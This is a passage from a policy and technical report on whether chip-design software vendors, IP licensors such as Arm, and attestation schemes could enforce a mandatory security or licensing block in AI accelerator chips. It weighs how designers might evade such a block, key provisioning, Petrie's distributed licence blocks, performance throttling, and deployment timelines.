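If the tool added the block during synthesis instead, the engineer could edit the netlist, which is also a text file. A later Synopsys tool might check for the block and stop if it was missing, but the engineer could do the placement and routing with Cadence's software, since the files use common formats. Engineers also make late changes after layout to fix bugs, and they could disconnect a block the same way. Such changes would require new checks and could delay the chip, though a large design company has the staff to handle this.

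The designer could also keep the block but leave it unconnected. It would take up space on the chip and might answer queries, but would control nothing. Ordinary synthesis software might then delete it automatically, since these tools are designed to remove logic that has no effect. The synthesis script in OpenROAD's *User Guide* has a step for removing unused elements. Synthesis tools also sometimes try to optimise away genuine countermeasures against side-channel attacks, Nicole Fern, an analyst at the security company Riscure, told New Electronics. An inspector who found a block missing or damaged might therefore struggle to prove that anyone had removed it deliberately.

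Vendors could try to prevent edits by encrypting the part of the design that contains the block. This would make it harder for engineers to trace faults near the block, and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA would all have to support the same encrypted format. Encryption would not protect the connections outside the block, which designers need access to in order to build the rest of the chip.

A government could make it illegal to remove the security block. That might work well, but the legal duty would then fall on the chip designer, and the software would only make compliance cheaper.

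### Could the final checks enforce it?

Sign-off looks like a better place for enforcement because every layout has to pass it. Most advanced layouts go through Siemens' Calibre, although TSMC, Samsung and Intel also certify rival programs such as Synopsys IC Validator and Cadence Pegasus. If all of these programs rejected any AI chip without a security block, it would not matter which tools the designer had used earlier or what edits it had made.

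EDA vendors supply the checking software, but the foundry decides which checks a layout must pass. The designer normally runs the checks on its own computers, so if the software rejected a layout, the designer could use an older version or send the layout to the foundry anyway. To make the check binding, the foundry would have to enforce it using the vendors' software. It would need to add the check to its sign-off requirements, repeat it on the file it receives (or demand a result that the designer cannot forge), and turn away customers whose chips fail.

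The software would also need a way to recognise a working block. The existing check that the layout matches the netlist does not help, because the designer provides both. If the block is disconnected in both, the layout passes.

The block would be easiest to recognize as hard IP, because it would have the same shape in every chip made on a given process. The software could search for that shape and compare it with a reference copy. Soft IP would be harder to find because it looks different in every layout, and Leef notes that a modern layout can contain more than ten billion polygons. Watermarks might help, and AISS aimed to develop some that would survive each stage of design and remain readable in the finished silicon. However, a watermark shows only that a block is present, not whether it can do anything.

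To establish that the block works, an inspector would have to trace its connections to the rest of the chip and confirm that no path bypasses it. Synopsys says in its marketing material that ordinary testing can show that a chip does what its specification requires, but that it is much harder to show that the chip does nothing more. A hidden bypass is one such extra function. Jason Oberg of the security verification company Cycuity told New Electronics that engineers often have to run a chip's full software to verify its security, and that a set of secure parts does not guarantee a secure whole. The foundry normally receives neither the RTL nor the software.

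DARPA funded work on part of this. Leef listed a project called ARCHS, for checking security design rules in RTL, gates and layouts. Such checks can find known mistakes in a design whose owner wants to fix them. Catching an owner who knew the rules and deliberately hid a bypass would be considerably harder.

A foundry or test facility could get stronger evidence from the first finished chips. Under AISS, each chip was meant to register its identity with a secure server when it first powered on during wafer testing. A regulator could also require a valid attestation at that point and compare the number of registered chips with the number manufactured. This would catch a block that did not respond, but not one that responded without controlling anything. The foundry and test facility would have to cooperate, but the EDA vendor would not.

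### Keeping a record of the design

Signed records would interfere least with the designer's work. When a tool processed a design that contained the block, it could sign a statement giving the block's version and a hash of the output file. The next tool would confirm that its input matched the hash, then sign a statement about its own output. The foundry would receive a chain of statements covering the steps from the RTL to the layout. If someone had edited a file between two steps, the hashes would not match.

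Synopsys built something close to this for AISS. Deirdre Hanford, then its chief security officer, described a cloud environment that authenticated the design's inputs, the changes that tools made and the tools' users (Land (2022), in *Advancing IC Design and Test Automation*). It could trace a design to the masks and follow the chips through testing, use and disposal. Hanford said the environment went well beyond the usual commercial process.

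Most chip designers run the software on servers that they control, and many add their own scripts between commercial tools. Each script would break the chain unless it could also sign statements, but then the designer could sign false ones. A government might require designers of AI chips to use a controlled cloud environment, but the designers would have to trust that environment with their most valuable secrets. Even a complete chain would show only that an approved block had gone through the tools, but the designer might have left the block unconnected from the start.

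A signed record would still be useful for a company that wanted to comply and needed to prove it, or for one that feared prosecution for a false statement. It would also give auditors a starting point, and it would cost vendors less to add than the other measures.

### Who would pay for it

EDA vendors have had little commercial reason to build any of this. New Electronics reported that Adam Kimura of the research organisation Battelle told a San Francisco workshop, held after the US passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, that there was "not yet a clear business case". He thought this was partly because nobody had found a way to put a value on security. Some chip companies have customers who demand high security, but this has not led to spending on design tools. Smartcards are an exception, because the industry has priced the risk.

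Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told the same workshop that many companies have only one hardware security specialist and would benefit from push-button tools. But the companies that most need help are often the least willing to pay for it. Leef said makers of consumer devices such as Ring and Fitbit have no interest in hardware security because they focus on getting products to market quickly.

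A legal requirement would create demand for automatic insertion, though perhaps not much. The few companies that design most advanced AI chips would probably adapt the security blocks they already have, so a tool that inserted one for them would have very few customers. Vendors might recover their development costs more easily by selling the block as IP or charging for the compliance records. If governments wanted automatic insertion, they would probably have to pay for its development, as DARPA did.

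### The risk of making the tools a target

Design software that adds logic to every customer's chip would be a very attractive target for attackers. Someone who took control of the vendor's update system or bribed the right engineer could insert a hidden weakness into chips from many competing companies at once. Those companies could not fix the flaw with a software update if it was in the silicon.

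Ordinary test insertion already involves some of this exposure. Adam Cron, an engineer at Synopsys, told New Electronics that the access given to scan-insertion tools can reveal everything inside a chip. The scan chains are also a risk because they are built to read out stored bits, some of which may be keys. Cron suggested that secure parts of a chip might need separate test patterns. A tool that inserted a security block would therefore have to keep the block's secrets away from the test circuits that another tool added later.

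Silent insertion would also weaken the checks that might reveal an attack. The equivalence check normally flags logic that is in the netlist but not in the RTL. It would have to ignore any block that synthesis software added on its own, and an attacker could try to hide other circuits under the same exemption. Tools that search for malicious hardware would have a similar problem because, according to Leef, they look for circuits that are rarely active and hard to trigger. A licensing block that did nothing until a licence expired would fit that description.

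Vendors could reduce these risks by announcing that their software adds the block, publishing the block's RTL and letting customers examine every change. Caliptra's public code shows that a root of trust does not have to be secret. Designers would have much more reason to trust the software, but they would also know exactly which circuits to remove.

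## Could Arm and other IP licensors require a security block?

Arm and other IP licensors could make a security block a condition of new licences. They are better placed to do so than EDA vendors because their circuits end up inside the chip. However, this condition would not cover most leading AI accelerators. Arm's processor designs mostly go into the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that work beside an accelerator, and the largest AI chip companies design their own security processors or share open-source ones. A licensor could instead tie the block to interface IP, the circuits that connect an accelerator to its memory and to other chips. Interface circuits are harder to replace than a root of trust, although the biggest designers make many of them in-house.

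### What Arm licenses

Arm's customers can license a finished core, a complete subsystem or the architecture alone.

A finished core is a whole processor design, such as an Arm Cortex or Neoverse core. The customer picks from the available options but may not change how the core works internally. AnandTech's *ARM Details Built on ARM Cortex Technology License* describes this limit as common to all Cortex licences at the time. Arm then introduced a licence that let customers request changes, but Arm still made the changes itself.

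A compute subsystem (CSS) is an assembled and tested combination of cores and the circuits that link them. The customer adds its own circuits around it. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) mentions subsystems based on RTL and others based on GDSII, the file format for finished layouts, so a subsystem can be soft or hard IP.

Under an architecture licence, the customer designs its own core and has the right to use Arm's instruction set, the list of instructions that lets the same software run on different chips. According to SemiAccurate, Arm gives these licensees specifications and a test suite that their core must pass, and they decide the rest. Apple and Qualcomm work this way, as TechCentral.ie's *Arm to compete with customers after launching AI chip* notes, and so does Nvidia for its Vera data-centre CPU.

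Many Arm customers now pay by subscription. Abbey explains in *Flexible Licensing, Boundless Innovation* that Arm Total Access includes the right to manufacture, while Arm Flexible Access lets a company experiment with many designs and pay licence fees only for those in its final chip, when it manufactures the chip. In March 2026, Arm had 56 Total Access licences and 329 Flexible Access licences in force. Arm already needs to know which of its designs a customer's chip contains to collect royalties, and it could ask for a declaration about a security block at the same time.

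### What Arm could add to a licence

Arm has the most control over finished cores and subsystems. It could put a security block in every new server subsystem and forbid customers from removing it. Under an architecture licence, Arm supplies no circuits, so it could only write the requirement into the specification or the contract.

There is a precedent for requiring a security block through the architecture specification, because Arm often introduces a feature as optional and makes it compulsory in a later version. For example, every core built to version 8.3 or later of the architecture for its larger processors must support pointer authentication, which detects tampering with the memory addresses that a program stores. But pointer authentication is part of the core itself, and software can easily test for it. A root of trust normally sits outside the main cores, so Arm would have to extend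 its requirements to parts of the chip that an architecture licence has traditionally left to the customer.

Any change to the cores would also take years to reach the market. Arm told investors in 2025 that designing a new processor can take two to three years, and that customers can need another two to three years to develop a chip with it. A block that Arm supplied separately could arrive sooner, but only in chips whose layout was not yet final.

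Existing licences are a harder problem, as Arm's dispute with Qualcomm shows. In 2021 Qualcomm bought Nuvia, a start-up with its own Arm architecture licence. Arm offered to let Qualcomm take over Nuvia's designs if it accepted the terms of Nuvia's licence, including the royalty rates. Qualcomm refused and relied on its own 2013 licence. Arm then terminated Nuvia's licence and sued.

Qualcomm's licence allowed it to use Arm's technology to design "Architecture Compliant Cores", as quoted in *Memorandum Opinion* (Noreika, 2025). Arm argued that this permission did not cover technology created under Nuvia's licence, but in December 2024 a jury found that Qualcomm's cores were licensed. Judge Noreika upheld that finding in September 2025, more than three years after Arm filed the case. The evidence included a message in which senior Arm employees called Qualcomm's licence "reasonably bombproof"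 until at least the mid-2020s.

The case suggests that Arm cannot easily impose new conditions on a company whose licence has years left to run, although the dispute did not concern security features and other licences may have different terms. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm's big win over Arm could reverberate throughout the industry* suggests that other architecture licensees may now develop custom designs without renegotiating. A security-block condition would probably take effect only when a customer renewed its licence or wanted a newer version of the architecture, unless a law overrode existing contracts.

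### How Arm's compliance tests work

Arm tests whether a core executes instructions correctly and whether the chip around it behaves as standard software requires. These tests are meant to let an operating system written for one Arm server run on another without changes.

An architecture licensee tests its core by running Arm's test programs and comparing the results with the specification. For the rest of the chip, Arm publishes a Base System Architecture, which covers parts such as timers and interrupt controllers, and a supplement for servers. Arm's *Architecture Compliance Suite* contains examples of the behaviour these documents require, so that designers can check their understanding.

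Designers run many of the tests on a simulated or emulated chip before tapeout. Cadence, which sells software for this step, points out that a chip that fails after manufacture may need costly software workarounds or a new production run. The chip's designer can later test the finished hardware and its firmware, then seek certification under Arm's SystemReady programme. Arm describes the tests as self-checking, and it lets companies declare their own compliance for one of the programme's two categories.

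Arm's system tests work because everyone involved wants the chip to pass. A server chip that cannot start a standard operating system is hard to sell, so its designer gains nothing by cheating. A designer that wanted to avoid a licensing block would have a reason to cheat, and could pass with a block that gave the correct test responses but controlled nothing. To catch this, Arm would need to inspect the design itself, which is far more intrusive than running its system tests.

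### Which security features are compulsory

Arm's best-known security features are mostly optional:

| Feature | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer authentication | Detects tampering with stored memory addresses | Compulsory in newer versions of the architecture |
| TrustZone | Separates a secure part of the system from ordinary software | Optional, but very common in phones |
| Confidential Compute Architecture | Protects a virtual machine from the software that manages it, and supports attestation | Optional in version 9 |
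| Secure boot and update rules | Set requirements for checking and updating firmware | Separate "Security Extension" to SystemReady |
| PSA Certified | Lets outside laboratories assess a chip or device | Voluntary |

The fourth row comes from a presentation by Arm (2021), which lists these rules separately from the basic server requirements. A server could therefore meet the basic requirements without meeting the security rules.

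TrustZone isolates software, though it sometimes appears on lists of roots of trust. It can protect the code that checks a chip's firmware, but the chip still needs a secret key and boot code that nobody can change. Requiring TrustZone would therefore not guarantee that a chip could prove its identity to an outsider. The Confidential Compute Architecture comes closer because it includes attestation, but it protects software on the CPU and reveals little about a connected accelerator.

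PSA Certified, a certification scheme that Arm founded with several testing laboratories, is probably the most useful model for a mandate because it shows how someone other than the licensor could do the checking. A laboratory reviews an applicant's answers to a questionnaire at the lowest level and attacks the product itself at higher levels. The scheme is aimed mainly at small connected devices and has no authority over companies that don't take part.

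### Root-of-trust products on the market

A designer that wants a root of trust can buy one from any of the main IP licensors. The products have broadly similar parts:

| Supplier | Product | Processor | Other main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | tRoot | ARC | Cryptographic circuits, random number generator, controllers for encrypted external memory |
| Cadence | Securyzr, from Secure-IC | Varies by version | Cryptographic circuits, key storage, random number generator, tamper sensors |
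| Rambus | CryptoManager Root of Trust | RISC-V | Cryptographic circuits, key storage, random number generator, protected memory |
| Arm | Runtime Security Engine, used in its server reference designs | Cortex-M | Cryptographic circuits, boot code, key storage, private memory |

According to Malloy's Synopsys white paper, *Securing Tomorrow's World*, early roots of trust responded only to requests from the main processor. Newer ones can start before the main processor, supply it with checked software, and monitor the chip without being prompted. A block that enforced rules against the chip's owner would need this independence, since the owner controls the software on the main processor.

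What the purchased hardware does still depends on its firmware. Synopsys supplies its security libraries as source code so that customers can write their own firmware for tRoot. The latest version can also boot from memory that the customer can update after manufacture, which helps with fixing bugs but makes the boot code less permanent. If a mandate required only "a root of trust from an approved supplier", a customer could easily comply with a block that did nothing for a regulator. The mandate would also have to specify the firmware and who may sign it.

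### What leading AI accelerators use

Nvidia designs its GPUs' security processors in-house. It has based many of the GPUs' control processors on RISC-V, an open instruction set that requires no licence from Arm. A condition in Arm's licences could apply to Nvidia's Grace CPU, which uses Arm's finished cores, and perhaps to later versions of Vera. It would not apply to the GPU, which does most of the AI computation.

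AMD is more exposed. It announced in 2012 that it would base a security processor, now called the AMD Secure Processor, on a small Arm core with TrustZone, and its accelerators also contain one. Arm could in theory attach conditions to that core. But AMD designs the circuits around the core and could replace it in a later generation. This would be much easier than replacing the main processor because customers do not run their own software on the security core.

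Google and Amazon put much of their security hardware in separate chips. Google's Titan chip sits on the server board and checks firmware before the main processor starts. Google has said much less about the security circuits inside its TPUs, the accelerators it designs with partners such as Broadcom. Amazon's Nitro chips handle networking, storage and security for its servers, including those with Trainium accelerators. Arm reports that Anthropic uses Trainium alongside tens of millions of cores in Amazon's Graviton CPUs, which are based on Arm's architecture. Even so, a rule requiring a security block in Graviton would not put one in Trainium.

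Designers can also avoid commercial security IP by using Caliptra, which Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft founded, or OpenTitan, which began at Google. *Root of Trust* (Shirodkar, 2025) lists a RISC-V processor and several cryptographic circuits as OpenTitan's main parts. The Earl Grey chip shows that OpenTitan's design works in silicon. Any company can copy and change either project's code without asking a licensor.

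None of the four companies appears to depend on a complete root of trust from Synopsys, Cadence, Rambus or Arm. A requirement on those products would mainly affect smaller companies and newcomers that lack their own security teams, and it might even push them towards Caliptra. A government that wanted a common block in Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators would probably do better to work with the Caliptra project, though its members would have to agree to add functions that their customers have not requested.

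### Tying the block to memory and chip-to-chip links

An accelerator needs memory and a connection to its host computer, whereas a licensed root of trust is optional. It also increasingly needs die-to-die links, which join several pieces of silicon in one package. Synopsys has large shares of the licensed market for DDR memory and PCIe interfaces. Even Arm bought this technology for its own data-centre CPU, according to Electronics Media's *Synopsys Supports New Arm AGI CPU with Full-Stack Design Solutions*.

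A licensor could use this dependence in two ways. It could license an interface only to customers who promised to include a security block, which would be simple but would rely on trust. Or it could design the interface to work only with the block. At power-on, the block would check the chip's firmware and licence, then send a key or signal that enabled the memory interface. If a designer removed the block, the accelerator could not read its memory.

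Some of the necessary connections already exist. Data now moves too quickly for a central security block to encrypt all of it, so designers place encryption circuits next to each interface. Malloy explains that tRoot generates, stores and delivers the keys for these circuits in memory, PCIe, Ethernet and die-to-die links, checks whether policy allows their use, and can revoke them. But the encryption is meant to protect the customer's data, and an interface can normally work without it. A mandatory version would have to remove the option to turn it off.

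How easily a designer could avoid the lock would depend heavily on where the licensor put it. An interface usually has a controller, which is digital logic that organises the data, and a physical layer, or PHY, which contains the analogue circuits that send and receive the signals. The controller often comes as soft IP, while the PHY usually comes as hard IP. The two meet at a standard connection, so a designer can combine a PHY from one supplier with a controller from another, or with a controller it wrote itself. Rambus, for instance, sells digital controllers for PCIe and for HBM, the stacked memory in most large accelerators. If the lock were in the controller, a designer could avoid it by writing its own.

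A lock inside the PHY would be much harder to remove. The designer receives the PHY as a finished layout, and cutting out part of it could disrupt the timing and electrical behaviour of the rest. Replacing the whole PHY would mean designing precise analogue circuits for a new manufacturing process and testing them in silicon, which takes specialist engineers and often more than one attempt. A soft root of trust is easy to delete from the RTL, and a separate hard one is only slightly harder to remove, because the designer can leave it out of the floorplan.

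Even a lock in the PHY can be bypassed if its enabling signal is a simple on/off wire, because the designer can connect that wire permanently to "on". To prevent this, the PHY would need to check a cryptographic message from the root of trust, which means adding logic and secret keys to a circuit that engineers try to keep small and fast. A bug in the check could also make an expensive accelerator useless.

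The largest AI chip companies could also avoid the licensors. Nvidia developed NVLink, the connection between its GPUs, and has its own teams for high-speed links. Broadcom also designs its own high-speed link circuits. Synopsys's share of licensed PCIe blocks therefore overstates its influence over leading accelerators. Its DDR share is an even weaker measure of that influence, since large accelerators mostly use HBM.

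A rule in an interface standard would apply to more chips than a rule in one company's IP. The PCIe standard already has optional features for encrypting a link and for authenticating the device at the other end. If they became compulsory, a host computer could reject an accelerator that failed authentication, whoever designed its PCIe circuits. But chip companies help to write these standards and would have to agree to the change. The host would also have to enforce the requirement, and the owner of an AI data centre usually controls the host.

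Interface IP is therefore licensors' strongest option, at least against companies that buy it. A mandate would need to cover every major supplier of the interface, place the lock in the PHY and require a cryptographic check. It would still not cover any interfaces that Nvidia makes for itself.

### Arm as a chipmaker

In March 2026 Arm announced the AGI CPU, a data-centre processor that it sells as a finished chip. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Arm developed it with Meta for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human input. The chip has 136 cores and uses 300 watts, according to LeMagIT's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Arm (2026) has since described using the chip in complete server racks alongside accelerators.

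Arm can choose the AGI CPU's security block, have the identity keys installed during manufacture and sign the certificates, without having to persuade a licensee to include anything. If governments wanted to test a new form of attestation on a real data-centre product, Arm could now build that product. But the AGI CPU is a general-purpose processor, so they would learn little from such a trial about controlling the accelerators next to it.

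The move also makes Arm a less credible enforcer. To check whether a licensee had included a working block, Arm would need details of unreleased chips, some of which might compete with its own. Arm warns in its annual report that customers who see a conflict may withhold sensitive plans, work with Arm less closely, look for other architectures or take legal action. Arm could not easily ignore this, because its five largest customers provided about 57% of its revenue in the year to March 2026.

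Some of the distrust is already public. In a second lawsuit, Qualcomm accused Arm of planning to become a chipmaker and of treating its licensees as competition (Laptop Mag, *Qualcomm accuses Arm of 'misrepresenting intentions' in update to second legal battle*). Qualcomm has an interest in making that argument, but the AGI CPU supports part of it. *AI Transforms the Chip Industry* (Cytera, 2026) also describes the chip as a departure from Arm's "traditional, neutral model". SoftBank, which owned about 87% of Arm in May 2025, adds to the problem because its own AI chip business is also an Arm customer.

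The industry has some experience with this conflict because Synopsys and Cadence sell IP to companies that compete with one another, but they do not sell AI chips in competition with those customers. If Arm took part in a mandate, an independent laboratory could protect licensees' secrets by inspecting their designs and giving Arm only a certificate of compliance. However, a government could demand the same certificate directly from chip designers, and that rule would also cover chips with no Arm technology.

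## Would a built-in block work once the chip is made?

A security block is useful to a regulator only if someone loads its keys, signs its firmware, runs a service that checks its reports, and acts when a check fails. For Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia controls the first three tasks and the customer decides how to respond to a failed check. EDA vendors have no role in these tasks, and an IP licensor normally supplies only the circuit and some starter firmware.

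How hard a chip is to unlock also depends on the block's design. Petrie proposes thousands of small licence-checking blocks, which would make a chip much harder to unlock than one central block would and add only about 0.5% to the transistor count of an Nvidia H100. But nobody has built such a chip, and any new block would take years to reach most of the world's AI hardware.

### Loading the keys

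A new chip leaves the wafer with blank fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a manufacturer turns it into a chip that can prove its identity:

1. A test machine unlocks the chip and checks that it works.
2. The machine burns in a set of tokens, which act as passwords for moving the chip to later stages of its life.
3. It moves the chip to the manufacturing stage and burns in the secret seed, along with hashes of the public keys that will check the firmware.
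4. The chip produces a request for a certificate for its identity key.
5. A secure signing machine on an isolated network confirms that the request is genuine and signs the certificate.
6. The test machine moves the chip to the production stage. From then on, only someone with an authorised key can open it for debugging, and the chip can never return to an earlier stage.

The chip's maker does this work or pays a test company to do it. Nvidia's GPUs also get their identity keys during manufacture, and Nvidia runs the certificate system for its own devices.

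The factory also has to keep the secrets safe. The Caliptra specification calls this critical because an eavesdropper could steal the seeds, but CHIPS Alliance leaves factory security out of its scope. A government that required the block would therefore need separate rules for the test line. It could also appoint its own certificate authority instead of relying on the chip designer's word.

### Signing the firmware

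Whoever signs the firmware decides what the block does. Gu and colleagues found that a security processor on the H100 checks Nvidia's signature on the GPU's main control firmware before starting it. Nvidia could use this power to add or remove a reporting function.

Caliptra's design allows for two signatures on each firmware update, one from the manufacturer and one from the chip's owner, so an owner such as a cloud company can refuse an update. This protects customers but would be awkward for a regulator, which holds neither key and would be asking the owner to approve firmware that restricts the owner.

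Control of the keys can also change after a chip is sold. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* procedure, the chip's creator or current owner endorses a new owner's keys. A similar procedure could give a regulator a key to chips already in use, but only if the existing key holders cooperated.

### Checking reports and acting on failures

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a reference document from the body that develops internet standards. It separates the verifier, which assesses a device's report, from the relying party, which decides what to do with the result.

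Nvidia runs the usual verifier for its GPUs as a cloud service. According to its privacy notice, Nvidia also collects IP addresses and the identity of each GPU that uses the service, information a regulator might want. Using another company's verifier may still involve Nvidia. Intel's service, for example, checks Intel's own processors but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia.

The relying party is normally the customer. NVIDIA tells customers in its documentation to set up a program that releases secrets, such as the keys to encrypted software, only after the GPU passes the check. A GPU that fails can still run other work, so an owner who doesn't need the secrets can ignore the result.

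The owner can also stop the reports. Nvidia's security model does not guarantee that the system will stay available, and whoever controls the host computer can cut it off at any time. A regulator would have to treat a missing report as a failed one and have some way to impose a penalty.

| Task | Who does it for an Nvidia GPU | What an EDA vendor or IP licensor could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Load keys | Nvidia and its manufacturers | Test software, or instructions for a licensed block |
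| Sign firmware | Nvidia | Initial firmware for a licensed block |
| Check reports | Nvidia's service, in most cases | A separate service, using Nvidia's reference values |
| Act on failures | The customer | Nothing |

### Thousands of small blocks

Petrie's design builds the penalty into the chip. Each small block works as follows:

1. The block generates a random nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
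2. The authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of governments, signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the block increases its usage allowance. This counter starts at zero each time the chip powers on.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the block stops the piece of logic it controls.

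To turn off a chip, the authoriser only has to stop issuing licences for it. It does not need to send an "off" signal, which might not reach a smuggled chip with no internet connection. The owner cannot reuse an old licence because it does not match the new nonce.

Each block would also do a small part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and an attacker who disabled the block could easily break that function. To get a usable chip, the attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, then repeat the work on the next chip. With one central check, a single success is enough to unlock a chip. The main version of the design also keeps no secret on the chip that a thief could extract.

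Petrie estimates the size from published circuits. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and he rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Then

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5%

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once each block had defences against physical attack, since such defences take up considerable space in payment cards. But even if each block were five times as large, all the blocks together would take up only 2.5% of the chip, so area is probably not the main obstacle.

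### What the design does not measure

This is a design on paper. Petrie has not reported a layout, a simulation or a test chip, so several costs remain unknown.

Timing is one problem. A signal that passes through a security block may arrive late, and one late signal can force the whole chip to run more slowly. Petrie suggests putting the blocks where the added delay wouldn't make a signal late, but the layout team would have to find thousands of such places. He accepts that this could complicate the physical design.

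Verification would also be harder. The designer would have to show that no block ever stops legitimate work, and an auditor would have to check that every useful path through the chip passes through several blocks. If some paths had no blocks, the chip's owner could rewrite its software to use only those paths.

False lock-outs could be very expensive. Petrie proposes licences that last several days, to leave time to repair a broken connection. But a chip's allowance returns to zero at power-on, so after a power cut every chip in a data centre would need a new licence before it could compute again.

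Licensing would create a lot of traffic. Petrie puts the nonces at roughly 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits each come to 160 kilobytes. Operators of isolated data centres may not want to send out even the smaller amount, because someone could hide stolen data in it. If each block needed one licence a day, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need ten billion signatures a day.

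An IP licensor could sell the block, and Petrie notes that adding licensed blocks is standard practice. But only the chip's designer can decide which circuits each block should control. Petrie says the scheme would need substantial work from the leading accelerator designers, so a government could not use it to bypass them.

### One central root of trust

A single root of trust would be much easier to add. Designers already know how to include one, and Caliptra's code is meant to go into different chips without modification. Some existing chips might not need new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chip would need to check firmware signatures, block a return to older firmware, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power,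 all of which are fairly common features.

Relying on one block is a weakness because, if most AI chips used the same design, a flaw in it would affect all of them. The manufacturer could fix a firmware bug with an update, but not a mistake in the circuits or the permanent boot code. Such flaws are common enough to plan for. Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a security feature in which researchers repeatedly found new weaknesses after its release.

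Open code such as Caliptra's lets more people look for mistakes before manufacture, but a flaw they miss could still affect every chip that uses the code. A government could limit this risk by approving several different roots of trust, though it would then have to evaluate each one.

Petrie's many blocks protect against an attacker who must alter each one physically, but any logical mistake in the circuit would be repeated in all 10,000 copies. He therefore suggests mixing several designs in each chip, some using different kinds of cryptography and some using none. This would add to the verification work.

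Theft of the authoriser's private key would defeat both approaches, because the thief could issue valid licences. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. The public key in his main design is part of the circuit, so if the matching private key were stolen, the authoriser could not replace the public key in chips already sold.

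*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a third design, which puts a central processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and passes all the chip's data through that processor. Ansari considers this easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it has a single point of failure. Nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip.

### Attackers who have the chip

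Nvidia and CHIPS Alliance both design their security features without requiring them to withstand attacks that involve opening the chip's package. That is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest administrator, but a regulator may face a chip owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

Ansari divides these opponents into three groups. Companies trying to avoid costs would mostly look for software flaws, and existing protections can deal with many of those. Well-funded criminal or private groups could also attack some chips physically. Governments could probably defeat almost any single chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be impractical. A government would be more dangerous if it inserted a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

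He therefore argues that the block can be breakable, as long as defeating it costs the first two groups more than complying and a government's tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. This standard seems realistic, but it depends on inspectors being able to examine the chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that a country may not trust the companies that supplied the chip, including the one that designed its security block. Inspectors would need to scan a finished chip and confirm that its layout matches the published code, which the paper lists as an unsolved research problem. A mandatory block from an American vendor would probably face the same distrust in China.

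### How ready each mechanism is

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that there is no clear way to build it. The ratings most relevant to a built-in block are:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Attestation based on existing commercial features | Near-term |
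| Attestation strong enough to resist a hostile government | Requires R&D |
| Metering of computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote disabling of chips | Requires R&D; speculative politically |

He based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Attestation has since improved in one respect. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs could not yet cover several GPUs working together, but by August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs. This makes attestation more useful for large models, though a frontier training run uses far more GPUs than one server holds.

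Some of the hardware needed for metering already exists. The H100 counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari thinks the counters could help a domestic regulator whose cloud companies cooperate, but considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

Remote disabling has the lowest rating for political reasons. It would let whoever controls the licences shut down another country's computers, and many governments would refuse to buy chips on those terms. Domestic law may also limit its use.

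### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip could also respond to a failed check by running more slowly. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) describes four controls in the GPU's memory system that reduce performance by an adjustable amount. Three act on the L2 cache, which holds recently used data for all the GPU's cores. They change its size, the delay in reaching it, and the rate at which it returns data. The fourth limits access to the small memory inside each core.

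In a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% while a language model was reading a prompt, but by only 3% while it was writing the answer. Making the delay eight times longer reduced performance by 3% during reading and 80% during writing. A regulator would therefore need at least two controls to slow both stages.

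The controls need little circuitry, at most about 10,700 flip-flops each, and the slowest takes full effect in under a tenth of a millisecond at the A100's clock speed. Most of the six non-AI programs in the test slowed down much less than the language models did.

This work makes enforcement more practical, because a false alarm would slow a data centre without shutting it down. But Ma and Forzani tested models in use, not in training, and assumed an attacker could not alter the chip. They leave open how to detect misuse and who could order a slowdown. They refer to Petrie's cryptography as one way to check that an order is genuine. The controls sit deep inside the memory system, so an outside vendor could not simply supply them as a separate block.

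### How long a change would take

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. On that schedule, a rule adopted at the start of 2027 would take full effect between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The rule would come too late for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which recently started shipping according to the research group Epoch AI, and probably for the generation after them.

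The second stage could go faster if AI chip sales keep growing at the current rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If this growth continued and every new chip had the block, then after one year, chips sold before the change would provide 40% (1 ÷ 2.5) of all the computing power ever sold. Their share would fall to 16% after two years and 6% after three. This is roughly in line with recent growth, as Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which left older chips with about a third of the total.

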